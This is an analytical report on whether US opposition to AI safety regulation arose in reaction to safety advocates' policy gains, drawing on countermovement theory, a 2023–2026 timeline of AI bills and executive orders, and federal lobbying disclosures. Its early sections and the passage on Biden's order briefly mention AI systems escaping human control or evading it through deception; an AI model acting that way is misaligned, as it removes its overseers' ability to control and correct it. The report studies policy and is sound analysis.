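# What lobbying and political spending records show about when opposition to AI safety arose

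## The claim that opposition to AI safety followed its policy successes

Two loose camps disagree about how the United States should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety advocates want rules against severe risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. These advocates include researchers, nonprofit groups and their donors, and they typically ask for safety tests before release, reports of serious incidents and legal liability for developers. Their opponents, who include many AI developers, investors, trade associations and free-market think tanks, think such rules hold back progress or business. Some companies side with both camps, since a developer can support a testing rule in one bill and oppose a liability clause in the next.

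Many accounts of AI politics say that safety advocates won a series of policy successes in 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and that their opponents organized in response. If policy successes do provoke opposition, advocates have to weigh that opposition against the benefits of each success. But if the industry would have built the same lobby anyway, advocates who held back for fear of provoking it gained nothing by doing so. Lobbying reports, election filings and tax returns are dated, so they can help show which came first. The evidence is almost entirely American, and the answer may not hold for Europe or China.

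### What makes opposition a countermovement

A countermovement is organized, sustained opposition to a social movement's goals that arises in interaction with that movement. Countermobilization means building that opposition by founding groups, hiring lobbyists and raising money.

Sociologists began studying countermovements in the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to the reform movements of the preceding years was growing stronger, and they have never agreed on one definition. Vidomus (2011) traces the disagreement in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of some thirty years of this research. McCarthy and Zald (1977) defined a countermovement as a body of opinion in the population that opposed a movement. Mottl (1980) required a conscious and organized collective effort to halt or reverse a social change. Lo (1982) objected that Mottl's definition would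 include environmentalists who fight air pollution, and reserved the term for a movement that mobilizes against another movement.

The part about interaction matters most for AI. An industry lobby is not a countermovement, however much it spends, if it would have grown to the same size without anyone worrying about AI safety.

The best-known account of when countermovements appear comes from the sociologists David S. Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, in "Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity" (1996). They give three conditions. First, the movement shows signs of success by getting its issues onto the public agenda, drawing media attention or influencing legislation. Second, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population. Third, political allies are available to the opposition. In Vidomus's summary, these allies are elites who feel threatened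 themselves and conclude that backing a countermovement could reverse the course of events.

The threat condition is a matter of degree. Any threat produces some opposition, but a narrow aim, such as saving one stretch of forest, produces less than an aim that touches broad symbols like family, prosperity or freedom. In AI policy, a reporting duty for a handful of the largest developers is a narrow aim, while a call to slow AI down is a broad one. Opponents can still present the reporting duty as an attack on prosperity.

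### Why the success condition is about dates

If opponents organize because a movement is winning, new groups, lobbyists and donations should appear mostly after its wins, with few before. The other two conditions, a threat to profits and allies in office, don't give such a clear date to check against. Regulation threatened AI companies' profits in every year they had any, and the amount at stake rose steadily as their business grew. Opponents' allies gain and lose office in elections, so a surge of opposition money after the presidential election of November 2024 could owe more to new allies in office than to anything safety advocates had won.

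In several older conflicts, opposition did follow a movement's successes. American supporters of abortion rights won their main victory, legalization in 1973, before they had united as a movement. They never matched it afterwards, partly because it set off conservative countermobilization. Jasper and Poulsen's 1993 study, which Vidomus describes at length, compared three campaigns against animal experiments in which the protesters had similar resources and tactics. The earliest campaign stopped the experiments completely. The later ones had a harder time, and some institutions continued their experiments. Government hardly intervened in any of the campaigns. Jasper and Poulsen argue that the results differed because the targets had organized in the meantime. A common body now helped institutions under attack by coordinating their replies, sharing information and teaching them to avoid blunders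 in front of the press.

The prediction is loose, though, partly because it is unclear which event to count from. Meyer and Staggenborg's signs of success include media attention, which can come well before any law. A policy gain is narrower. It is a dated government act that advances what AI safety advocates asked for, or a bill that makes such an act likely. Policy gains are much easier to date than attention, but counting from them sets the starting point late. If the headlines of spring 2023 alarmed opponents and they hired lobbyists that summer, they would appear to have moved first when measured against an executive order in October.

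The theory also doesn't specify how long the reaction should take. In a 1987 essay that shaped much of the later work, Zald and Useem argued that countermobilization follows the movement's own mobilization, but they conceded that the gap can be quite large. Without an upper limit on that gap, any rise in lobbying after 2023 fits the theory, so a useful test needs a short window chosen in advance.

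The size of a victory also affects whether it provokes a countermovement. Researchers broadly agree that a crushing victory does not, because the losers see no hope of reversing it, but such victories are rare. By this reasoning, partial and reversible gains should provoke the most opposition. Examples include an executive order that the next president can revoke and a bill that still awaits a signature. Much of what safety advocates won in 2023 and 2024 was of this kind, so the theory gives at least some reason to expect a reaction.

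### Four explanations and the order each implies

Opposition to AI safety exists in late 2026. At least four explanations could account for how it arose, and they differ in what should have happened first.

| Explanation | Order of events it implies |
|---|---|
| Reaction to gains | Safety advocates win something. Soon afterwards opponents found groups, hire lobbyists and raise money, and they aim these at what the advocates won. |
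| Ordinary industry growth | ChatGPT appears in November 2022 and AI becomes a larger business and a larger topic. AI lobbying climbs on every subject, with no change of pace at safety's gains. |
| Opposition already in place, or acting in anticipation | Opponents are at work before the first gain, for older reasons or because they see rules coming. |
| Reverse order | An established technology lobby comes first. Safety groups organize against it, and their growth follows the lobby's. |

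The best large-scale evidence that opposition follows policy successes comes from research on climate politics. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) identifies 548 nonprofit organizations in 51 countries that work against climate action. It then estimates, for up to 164 countries between 1990 and 2018, the odds that a country had ever had such an organization by a given year, based on conditions the year before. Countries with more environmental treaties in force, older environment ministries, more environmental groups and more climate laws were more likely to have had one. The predicted probability was 50 percent for the countries most committed to environmental protection and under 20 percent for the least committed. Economic interest was a poor predictor. Greenhouse gas emissions and industrial activity had no consistent effect, and countries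 that earned more from oil were less likely to have had an opposing organization.

Furuta and Bromley's reasons for singling out government action apply fairly well to AI. A law makes far more people aware of an issue than scattered activists can, imposes costs, and gives opponents a target. But their result is better evidence of where opposition appears than of when. Of the 51 countries, 25 already had an organization at the start of the period, so for about half the sample the data cannot show which side moved first. The statistical model also combines differences between countries with changes within them, so part of the finding may be that greener countries have more opponents of green policy, which would not show that the opponents came second.

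The same study gives a reason to take ordinary growth seriously as an explanation. Furuta and Bromley built an index of a country's general capacity to produce organizations, based on its ties to international nongovernmental bodies, its count of non-environmental associations and its number of social ministries. In every model they ran, countries that scored higher on the index were predicted to have more counter-climate organizations. The parallel in AI is ordinary industry growth. Lobbying would be expected to rise as AI became a larger business and a larger topic, whether or not safety advocates won anything.

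Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States from 1945 to 2015. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew wide public attention, but the gun rights groups, which had steadier revenue, kept growing for longer and depended much less on such moments. If AI companies resemble the gun rights groups, their political spending may respond only weakly to particular events, even where the original motive was to stop safety rules. A steady rise in spending would then be poor evidence against the claim that the companies were reacting to AI safety's policy successes.

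Opposition can also predate the gains, as climate politics again shows. The Global Climate Coalition, a coalition of American business interests, began in 1989, one year after governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, and three years before the first climate treaty. Its members had not yet lost anything, but they could see that climate policy might be coming. Friends of Science, a Canadian group that is also part of what researchers call the counter climate change movement, instead responded to existing policy. It dates from 2002, and its declared purpose was to challenge the science and economics of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that governments had adopted in 1997.

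An organization's founding date can be a misleading guide to when it began opposing a policy. The National Rifle Association was founded in 1871 and for most of a century promoted marksmanship and gun safety without actively opposing regulation. According to The Opportunity Agenda's *Gun Safety Case Study* (2022), factions inside it began to press for a political role only after Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968, the first federal gun control law in thirty years. The association was therefore founded 97 years before the law but turned to politics in reaction to it. Furuta and Bromley had the same problem with the American Petroleum Institute (1919) and the Heritage Foundation (1973). They asked organizations when their climate work had begun but could not get exact dates, so they used founding years and treated organizations founded before 1990 as if they had started that year.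 The same problem arises with a think tank that had argued against regulation for decades before it published anything on AI, and the relevant date is when it turned to AI.

The reverse order, in which industry lobbying came first, is plausible because it fits how most movements describe themselves. Mottl thought that movements challenge groups higher up the social scale, while countermovements resist challenges from below. By that definition, a small set of safety nonprofits facing some of the richest companies in the world is an ordinary movement, and the companies' lobbyists were there before it. Each side can also influence the other. An organized opponent gives a movement a threat to cite when raising money and helps it keep its supporters, so some of the growth on the safety side could be a response to industry lobbying. Meyer and Staggenborg themselves thought that the labels "movement"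 and "countermovement" stop being useful as a conflict continues, and preferred to speak of opposing movements from then on. Peleg, who studied the Israeli groups Gush Emunim and Peace Now, dropped the idea that one side must come first.

These explanations can all be true at once, for different organizations or even for the same one. A trade association may have had lobbyists in Washington for decades, added more during the AI boom, and assigned some of them to oppose a particular safety bill in the month it looked likely to pass. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with lobbying that AI safety's policy gains did not affect.

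### Whether a company defending its profits belongs

Much of the money in AI politics comes from companies, so the size of the supposed countermovement depends heavily on whether their lobbying counts.

Mottl's definition supports a broad use of "countermovement" because it depends on what people do, not on their motives. A company that joins with others to stop a safety law is making a conscious, collective effort to halt a change. Mottl also held that countermovements begin with resistance inside institutions, such as lobbying, and that open protest comes later. Historians of labor have applied the word to employers. Voss attributes the collapse of the Knights of Labor, a nineteenth-century American union federation, to a powerful employers' countermovement provoked by the union's rapid gains. A narrow use would also be easy to evade, since industry lobbies often set up front groups that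 look independent and can use rougher tactics than a company answerable to its shareholders would risk.

But Meyer and Staggenborg allowed that threatened elites may oppose a movement as a pressure group, without forming a countermovement. American cigarette makers, for example, tried to foster a movement against limits on smoking in public places, but many smokers supported the limits, and citizen opposition stayed weak and scattered. The industry had plenty of lobbyists but no countermovement, so it would have been a mistake to treat the lobbyists as one.

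Furuta and Bromley include trade associations, such as the American Sheep Industry Association, and leave out for-profit firms. That is a reasonable way to study civil society, but their finding about economic interest provides little evidence about the companies with the most direct economic interest, because those companies are not in the data.

Counting all AI lobbying as countermovement activity would make the claim true whatever safety advocates did, because American industries lobby, and growing industries lobby more. A better test is how a company behaves. A company is part of the countermovement if it persistently opposes safety proposals in particular and shifts its effort as the advocates shift theirs, even if its only motive is profit. A chip maker that lobbies on tariffs is not, even if every report it files mentions AI. This test is hard to apply because disclosure forms seldom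 show which side of a proposal a company was on.

### The records that carry dates

Meyer and Staggenborg expected conflicts of this kind to arise and last more easily in federal systems, where different levels of government compete and a side that loses at one level can try another. This applies to AI because opponents of state AI laws can ask the federal government to preempt them, or override them with a federal rule. The useful records therefore come from both the state and federal levels, and there are four kinds.

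Federal lobbying reports list clients, topics and the total money involved. Lobbying firms and organizations with their own lobbyists file them every three months. In some states, lobbying records are detailed enough to tie an organization to an individual AI bill. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Their filings give the dates and amounts of donations and spending. The budgets of think tanks and advocacy groups appear mainly in Form 990, the yearly tax return in which US nonprofits report their income, spending and grants.

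## Which events count as policy gains for AI safety, and when they happened

Opponents can react to a bill on up to three dates: when a legislator announces or introduces it and the threat becomes visible, when a governor or president signs it and secures the gain, and when the gain is lost through a veto, a repeal or a later law that removes the bill's main duties.

Opponents do much of their work between a bill's introduction and its signing, while they can still amend or kill it. Dating a policy gain from the signing would therefore make many of them seem to have acted first.

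A bill counts as a policy gain only once it makes a new law likely, and people can disagree about when that happens. Introducing a bill is not enough, because legislators introduce far more bills than they pass. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

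### The main events, 2023 to 2026

In the table, "attention" means publicity without a government decision, and "defense" means the defeat of a proposal that would have blocked safety rules.

| Date | Event | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate hearing on AI oversight | Attention | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests licensing powerful models |
| May 30, 2023 | Extinction-risk statement | Attention | Researchers and company heads call AI extinction risk a global priority |
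| July 21, 2023 | Voluntary commitments | Weak gain | Seven companies promise the White House safety tests before release |
| September 13, 2023 | California's SB 294 | Threat | Outline of a law on testing, disclosure and liability |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's executive order | Gain | Developers of the largest models must report to the government |
| November 1–2, 2023 | First AI safety institutes | Gain | The US and UK governments announce bodies to test advanced models |
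| February 7, 2024 | SB 1047 introduced in California | Threat | Safety duties for developers of the largest models |
| April 10, 2024 | Colorado's SB 24-205 introduced | Threat | Duty to guard against discrimination by AI systems |
| May 17, 2024 | Colorado's governor signs SB 24-205 | Gain, mostly on another subject | As above, with duties to start in 2026 |
| August 28–29, 2024 | SB 1047 passes | Gain, awaiting signature | Safety protocols, audits, incident reports and lawsuits by the state |
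| September 29, 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Loss | None of those duties takes effect |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Loss | The federal reporting duty loses its basis |
| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Gain, awaiting signature | Safety protocols and incident reports |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws | Defense | States remain free to regulate AI |
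| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Gain | Published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Threat of loss | Lawsuits and funding conditions against states |
| December 19, 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Gain | A negotiated version, closer to SB 53 |
| May 14, 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 act | Loss, mostly on another subject | The duty to prevent discrimination disappears |
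| June 4, 2026 | Draft House bill | Mixed | Duties on catastrophic risk, with three years of preemption |
| September 2026 | Draft Senate bill | Mixed | Power to block unsafe models, with preemption |

The May 2023 hearing and statement were not policy gains, because no government decided anything. Both are signs of success in Meyer and Staggenborg's broader sense, because they put the risk on the public agenda. They are also awkward starting points for an account of industry opposition, because Altman asked for regulation at the hearing and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement.

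The White House secured the July commitments, but the companies faced no legal penalty for breaking them, so opponents had little to fight. The safety institutes tested models and wrote guidance but could not stop companies from releasing them.

### One aim among eight in Biden's order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Its eight aims are, in order, safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Unions and civil rights groups had reason to see the order as partly a gain for their own causes.

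Safety advocates got most of what they wanted in section 4. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building or planning to build the most powerful models. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No company had to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

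The order defined the models of concern partly by their dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. These dangers are close to the core concerns of AI safety, so the order counts as a policy gain. But a company that lobbied on the order in early 2024 might have cared only about immigration rules for engineers or the government's plans for buying AI.

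Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on the West Bank. The statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but doesn't mention AI. The revocation is therefore better evidence of the election's effect than of AI lobbying in the preceding months. A second order, issued three days later, did address AI. It directed officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025), so the policy loss was not complete on January 20.

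### SB 1047 never became law

California's SB 1047 fits safety advocates' aims much better than Biden's order. One of its three sponsoring groups was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that had organized the extinction-risk statement. The bill used Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations and applied only to models that would cost more than $100 million to train. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from the office of the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as a way to carry federal safety work forward while Congress was paralyzed and the future of Biden's order was in doubt.

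Wiener had given the industry nearly five months' warning. SB 294, which his office described in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, was an "intent bill", a statement of plans that could not yet move through the legislature. It proposed safety testing, disclosure to the state and strong liability for foreseeable harm. Wiener invited comments from industry leaders before writing the full text. He published this outline 47 days before Biden signed his order, so a specific proposal was already public if a company began to worry about AI safety rules in early October 2023.

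The version of SB 1047 that passed would have required developers to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state attorney general and be able to shut a model down fully. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

By the time the legislature passed SB 1047, it was weaker than the bill Wiener had introduced. On August 15, after what Tech Policy Press calls industry engagement, legislators replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped a proposed regulator and lowered the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Opponents had therefore organized well enough to win concessions two weeks before the final votes, so dating their reaction from the bill's passage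 would place it too late.

I would treat SB 1047 as a threat from February 2024 and a policy gain from late August, though May is also a reasonable date for the gain. The California Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May. The Assembly approved the final text 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom then had a month to decide, and nobody outside his office could be sure what he would do.

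Counting only signed laws would exclude SB 1047 and leave Colorado's law, which is mostly not about AI safety, as the only policy gain in 2024.

The veto did not remove the threat of regulation either, so companies still had good reason to keep their lobbyists. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. In arguing against the bill, he also cited the guidance being written by the US AI Safety Institute, which was itself an earlier gain for safety advocates.

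Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, exactly one year after he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 followed the recommendations of a group of experts that Newsom had convened. Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and that it protects whistleblowers. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or yearly audits.

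### Colorado's law is mostly about discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act addresses algorithmic discrimination, not AI that escapes control or helps build a weapon, though accounts of AI regulation often place it next to SB 1047. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes the act's central duty as reasonable care to protect consumers from such discrimination. The duty applied to developers and users of "high-risk" systems, which help make consequential decisions about people, for example on jobs or housing. Users also had to assess the systems' impact and offer people a way to appeal.

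Colorado's act is at most a marginal case under the definition of a policy gain. It still matters for timing because it gave companies another reason to lobby while SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature. The Colorado bill went from introduction to signature in 37 days, all within one quarter, so quarterly lobbying reports cannot separate lobbying prompted by the proposed bill from lobbying prompted by its enactment. Any rise in lobbying that quarter could also be a response to California's bill or to something unrelated to either bill.

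Opponents of AI regulation have treated AI safety and algorithmic discrimination together. When Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws in December 2025, the only one he named was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he argued might force AI models to produce false results.

The act's main duties never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The new law keeps notices to consumers. It also gives people who receive an adverse decision a right to request human review, according to Vivek's *Summary of Legislation*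 (2026). Companies thus had two years in which they could hope to undo the act, and a partial, reversible gain like this should attract sustained opposition.

### The defeated moratorium changed no law

In June 2025 Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the result a loss for the Silicon Valley leaders who had pushed the measure, which was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

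The vote was a successful defense for safety advocates in a fight that opponents of state regulation had started. It created no new rule and left states' power to regulate AI unchanged.

Safety advocates had help in defeating the moratorium on state AI enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's critics. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped lead the effort to remove it, was concerned with children's online safety and consumer privacy. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, cited robocalls and deepfakes in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

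The defeat could still have provoked opponents to organize, since they learned that Congress would not readily override the states for them. But New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, so super PACs that formed later that summer had at least two recent events to react to. The defeat was a defense of AI safety policy, and the RAISE Act was a likely gain.

### Preemption with safety rules attached

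In December 2025, Trump used an executive order to pursue some of what the Senate had refused. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but not for laws on catastrophic risk.

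An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the December 11 order counts as a threatened loss for AI safety rather than an actual one. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The congressional drafts of 2026 are harder to classify because they combine what each side wants. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft goes further on safety.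 It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Both drafts would replace state rules with federal ones, which is a gain for AI safety only if the federal rules are stronger. A company could lobby for the preemption clause and against the safety duties in the same meeting. It would be reacting to safety advocates' progress and trying to reverse it.

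### How the start date changes the answer

In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) of Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors AI regulation, counted the federal lobbyists whose reports mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. The yearly total was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. The count includes lobbyists on every side and for every purpose, so it cannot measure opposition to AI safety, but it shows how much the apparent growth in lobbying depends on the start date.

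| Clock starts | Starting event | How the rise during 2023 looks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing and extinction-risk statement | Much of it could have come afterwards, as a reaction |
| October 2023 | Biden's order | Ten months of the year had passed, so much of it probably came first |
| February 2024 | Introduction of SB 1047 | All of it came first |

If policy gains for AI safety are counted from February 2024, 878 of the 2,238 lobbyists added between 2022 and 2025 (39 percent) had already been added by then. The pace barely changed afterwards, with 891 more in 2024. Someone who counts from May 2023 can use the same numbers to describe nearly the whole increase as a response to safety advocates.

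A serious problem with the May date is that the extinction-risk statement closely followed two OpenAI product launches. It came six months after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and eleven weeks after the release of the more capable GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Companies take time to notice a new technology, decide what they want from Washington and hire lobbyists, so a rise in lobbying in the second half of 2023 is about what one would expect from the launches alone.

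Lobbyists often give that explanation. "The ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks," Joel Richard of the lobbying firm Invariant said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. He said clients wanted a market advantage or government contracts, and they could seek either without opposing the safety movement. Lobbyists have an interest in describing their work this way, but the description fits the range of industries that hired them.

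The first gain could be dated even earlier. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding consumer and civil rights principles. If Colorado's discrimination law counts as a safety gain, the blueprint probably should too, and then almost every AI lobbyist hired since the boom began was hired after a gain.

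October 30, 2023 is the better date for testing federal records, because the order Biden signed that day was a government act that imposed a safety duty. But he signed it 29 days into a quarter, so the lobbying reports for October to December mix work from before and after the signing. SB 1047 is a cleaner test, because it was introduced 14 months after ChatGPT's release and safety advocates had clearly asked for it. But companies that fought it in Sacramento had to disclose that work to California, and federal reports would capture little of it.

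## What a federal lobbying report records and what it leaves out

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995 and amended it in 2007 to make lobbyists disclose more information more often, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The act covers paid attempts to influence Congress and the federal executive branch. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect the filings. A company can work against an AI safety proposal for some time before it has to file anything, so its opposition can seem to have started later than it did.

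### Who has to register, and how soon

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate defines a client's lobbyist as someone who is paid, contacts covered officials more than once, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and planning for the contacts count toward the 20 percent.

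The test applies to each person separately, so a good deal of work can go unregistered. In one of the guidance's examples, a law firm has two lawyers working for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent but doesn't talk to any officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, no matter how much the client pays it.

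Small amounts of lobbying are also exempt. Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has been exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists has been exempt if it spends $16,000 or less. From 2021 to 2024 the thresholds were $3,000 and $14,000, and the next adjustment comes in 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. A large AI company exceeds these thresholds almost at once, but a small advocacy group might not.

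Registration is due within 45 days of a client hiring someone to make more than one contact, or of the second contact if that comes first. The registration form gives an effective date, which is far more precise than anything in the quarterly reports. Bloomberg Law reported that, according to a filing dated December 22, 2023, lobbyists at the law firm Akin Gump had worked for OpenAI since November 21. That was 22 days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Another firm, DLA Piper, had begun lobbying for OpenAI in October, probably before the signing. The quarterly reports for October to December would put both hires in the same period.

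A registration shows only when a lobbying firm began working for a client, or when an organization first used its own lobbyists. A company that has already registered adds any new in-house lobbyist to its next quarterly report instead of registering again. Many of the biggest organizations in AI lobbying had registered long before ChatGPT. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's filing for the end of 2023 lists August 6, 2007 as the effective date for the Chamber as a client, and that date doesn't show when the Chamber started lobbying on AI.

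A client can also pay a firm to monitor a bill without either of them registering, because the duty to register begins only when the firm contacts officials or expects to. If a company paid for monitoring in the summer of 2023 and began lobbying the next winter, only the winter's work would appear in the record.

### OpenAI's report for the end of 2025

Every registrant files a quarterly lobbying report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. Lobbying firms file one for each client, while an organization with its own lobbyists files one for all its in-house work. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025, the quarter in which President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. OpenAI signed the report on January 20, 2026, the day it was due.

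| Field | OpenAI's entry | What a historian can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, for itself | The company has its own lobbyists |
| Period | Fourth quarter of 2025 | The work took place in a three-month window |
| Expenses | $890,000 | Lobbying costs on all subjects, to the nearest $10,000 |
| General issue areas | Computer industry; copyright, patent and trademark; science and technology | The broad fields, with a separate page for each |
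| Specific issues | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy | The topics, in the company's own words |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce and Labor departments | The institutions, but not the officials |
| Lobbyists | Four people, two of them on copyright | The size of the team, and who joins or leaves between quarters |

OpenAI's $890,000 covers more than its in-house lobbyists. Organizations that employ lobbyists must include in their total what they pay outside firms, the lobbying share of their trade association dues, and the time of employees who lobby without meeting the 20 percent test, such as a chief executive who flies in for a meeting. Outside firms also report their fees, so adding their reports to OpenAI's counts those fees twice.

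The list of bodies contacted can show where a client directed its effort. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), a Public Citizen report, used this field to count the lobbyists who had contacted the White House for clients with AI business. The number rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. The report connects the rise with Biden's executive order on AI. But the number went up in every quarter of 2023, and Biden didn't sign the order until the fourth, so some of the lobbyists may have been trying to shape it before he signed.

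OpenAI's entries are too general to date anything so closely. Its lobbyists contacted the White House about AI in the same quarter as Trump's order, but the report doesn't mention the order, a bill or state laws. They could have discussed preemption or electricity for data centers.

*Page Two*, the Clerk of the House's line-by-line instructions, asks for much more and tells filers in capital letters to be specific. They should give a bill's number, title and relevant sections, and may not just repeat the general issue area. OpenAI wrote only "Artificial intelligence, copyright" on its copyright page. The Clerk and the Secretary of the Senate can query a report like this, but the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

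Anthropic, another large AI developer, gives more detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists two general issue areas, two numbered bills and five lobbyists. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists seven areas, twelve numbered bills and seven lobbyists. The two additional lobbyists suggest that Anthropic was lobbying more, and the longer list of bills probably reflects both more work and a busier Congress.

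The wording also changed. The earlier report includes "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance" among its topics. The later one has "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and a line on legislation, regulations and standards, and it uses the word "safety" only in the name of a package of bills on children's use of the internet. A search for "safety" would find both reports, but the later one only because of those bills.

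### Which side the client was on

The form has no field for whether a client supported or opposed a bill. Some states require lobbyists to disclose a position, but Congress does not.

Groups on opposite sides of an issue, such as copyright, can describe their lobbying in the same words. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, and its chairman, Mitch Glazier, says it has urged the White House and Congress not to weaken protection for intellectual property. Musicians, publishers and others have sued AI companies, including OpenAI, for training models on their work. OpenAI and the recording industry could both describe their lobbying as "artificial intelligence, copyright", and a count of AI lobbyists would include lobbyists for both.

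For well-known bills, a historian can often find the missing information in public letters, testimony or press statements. Doing this for a thousand clients is slow, and it doesn't work for a company that lobbied without commenting publicly.

### Money spent on everything at once

Filers report one sum for the quarter and don't divide it by topic. The Chamber's report for late 2023, which Cheng and Tanglis cite as an example of AI lobbying, also has a page on lawsuits. The bills on that page include one on settlement funds, and the Chamber was also lobbying for courts to require disclosure when outsiders finance a case. None of this has much to do with AI, but the total includes what it cost. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found that organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year. That figure covers every subject they lobbied on, so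 it is at best an upper limit on AI spending.

Bloomberg Government's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. They add up the fees that lobbying firms reported for clients with AI-related work, and Bloomberg Government warns that part of a fee may be for work on other issues. The figures also exclude the reports that organizations file on their own lobbying. This avoids counting outside firms' fees twice, but it omits spending on in-house teams at companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

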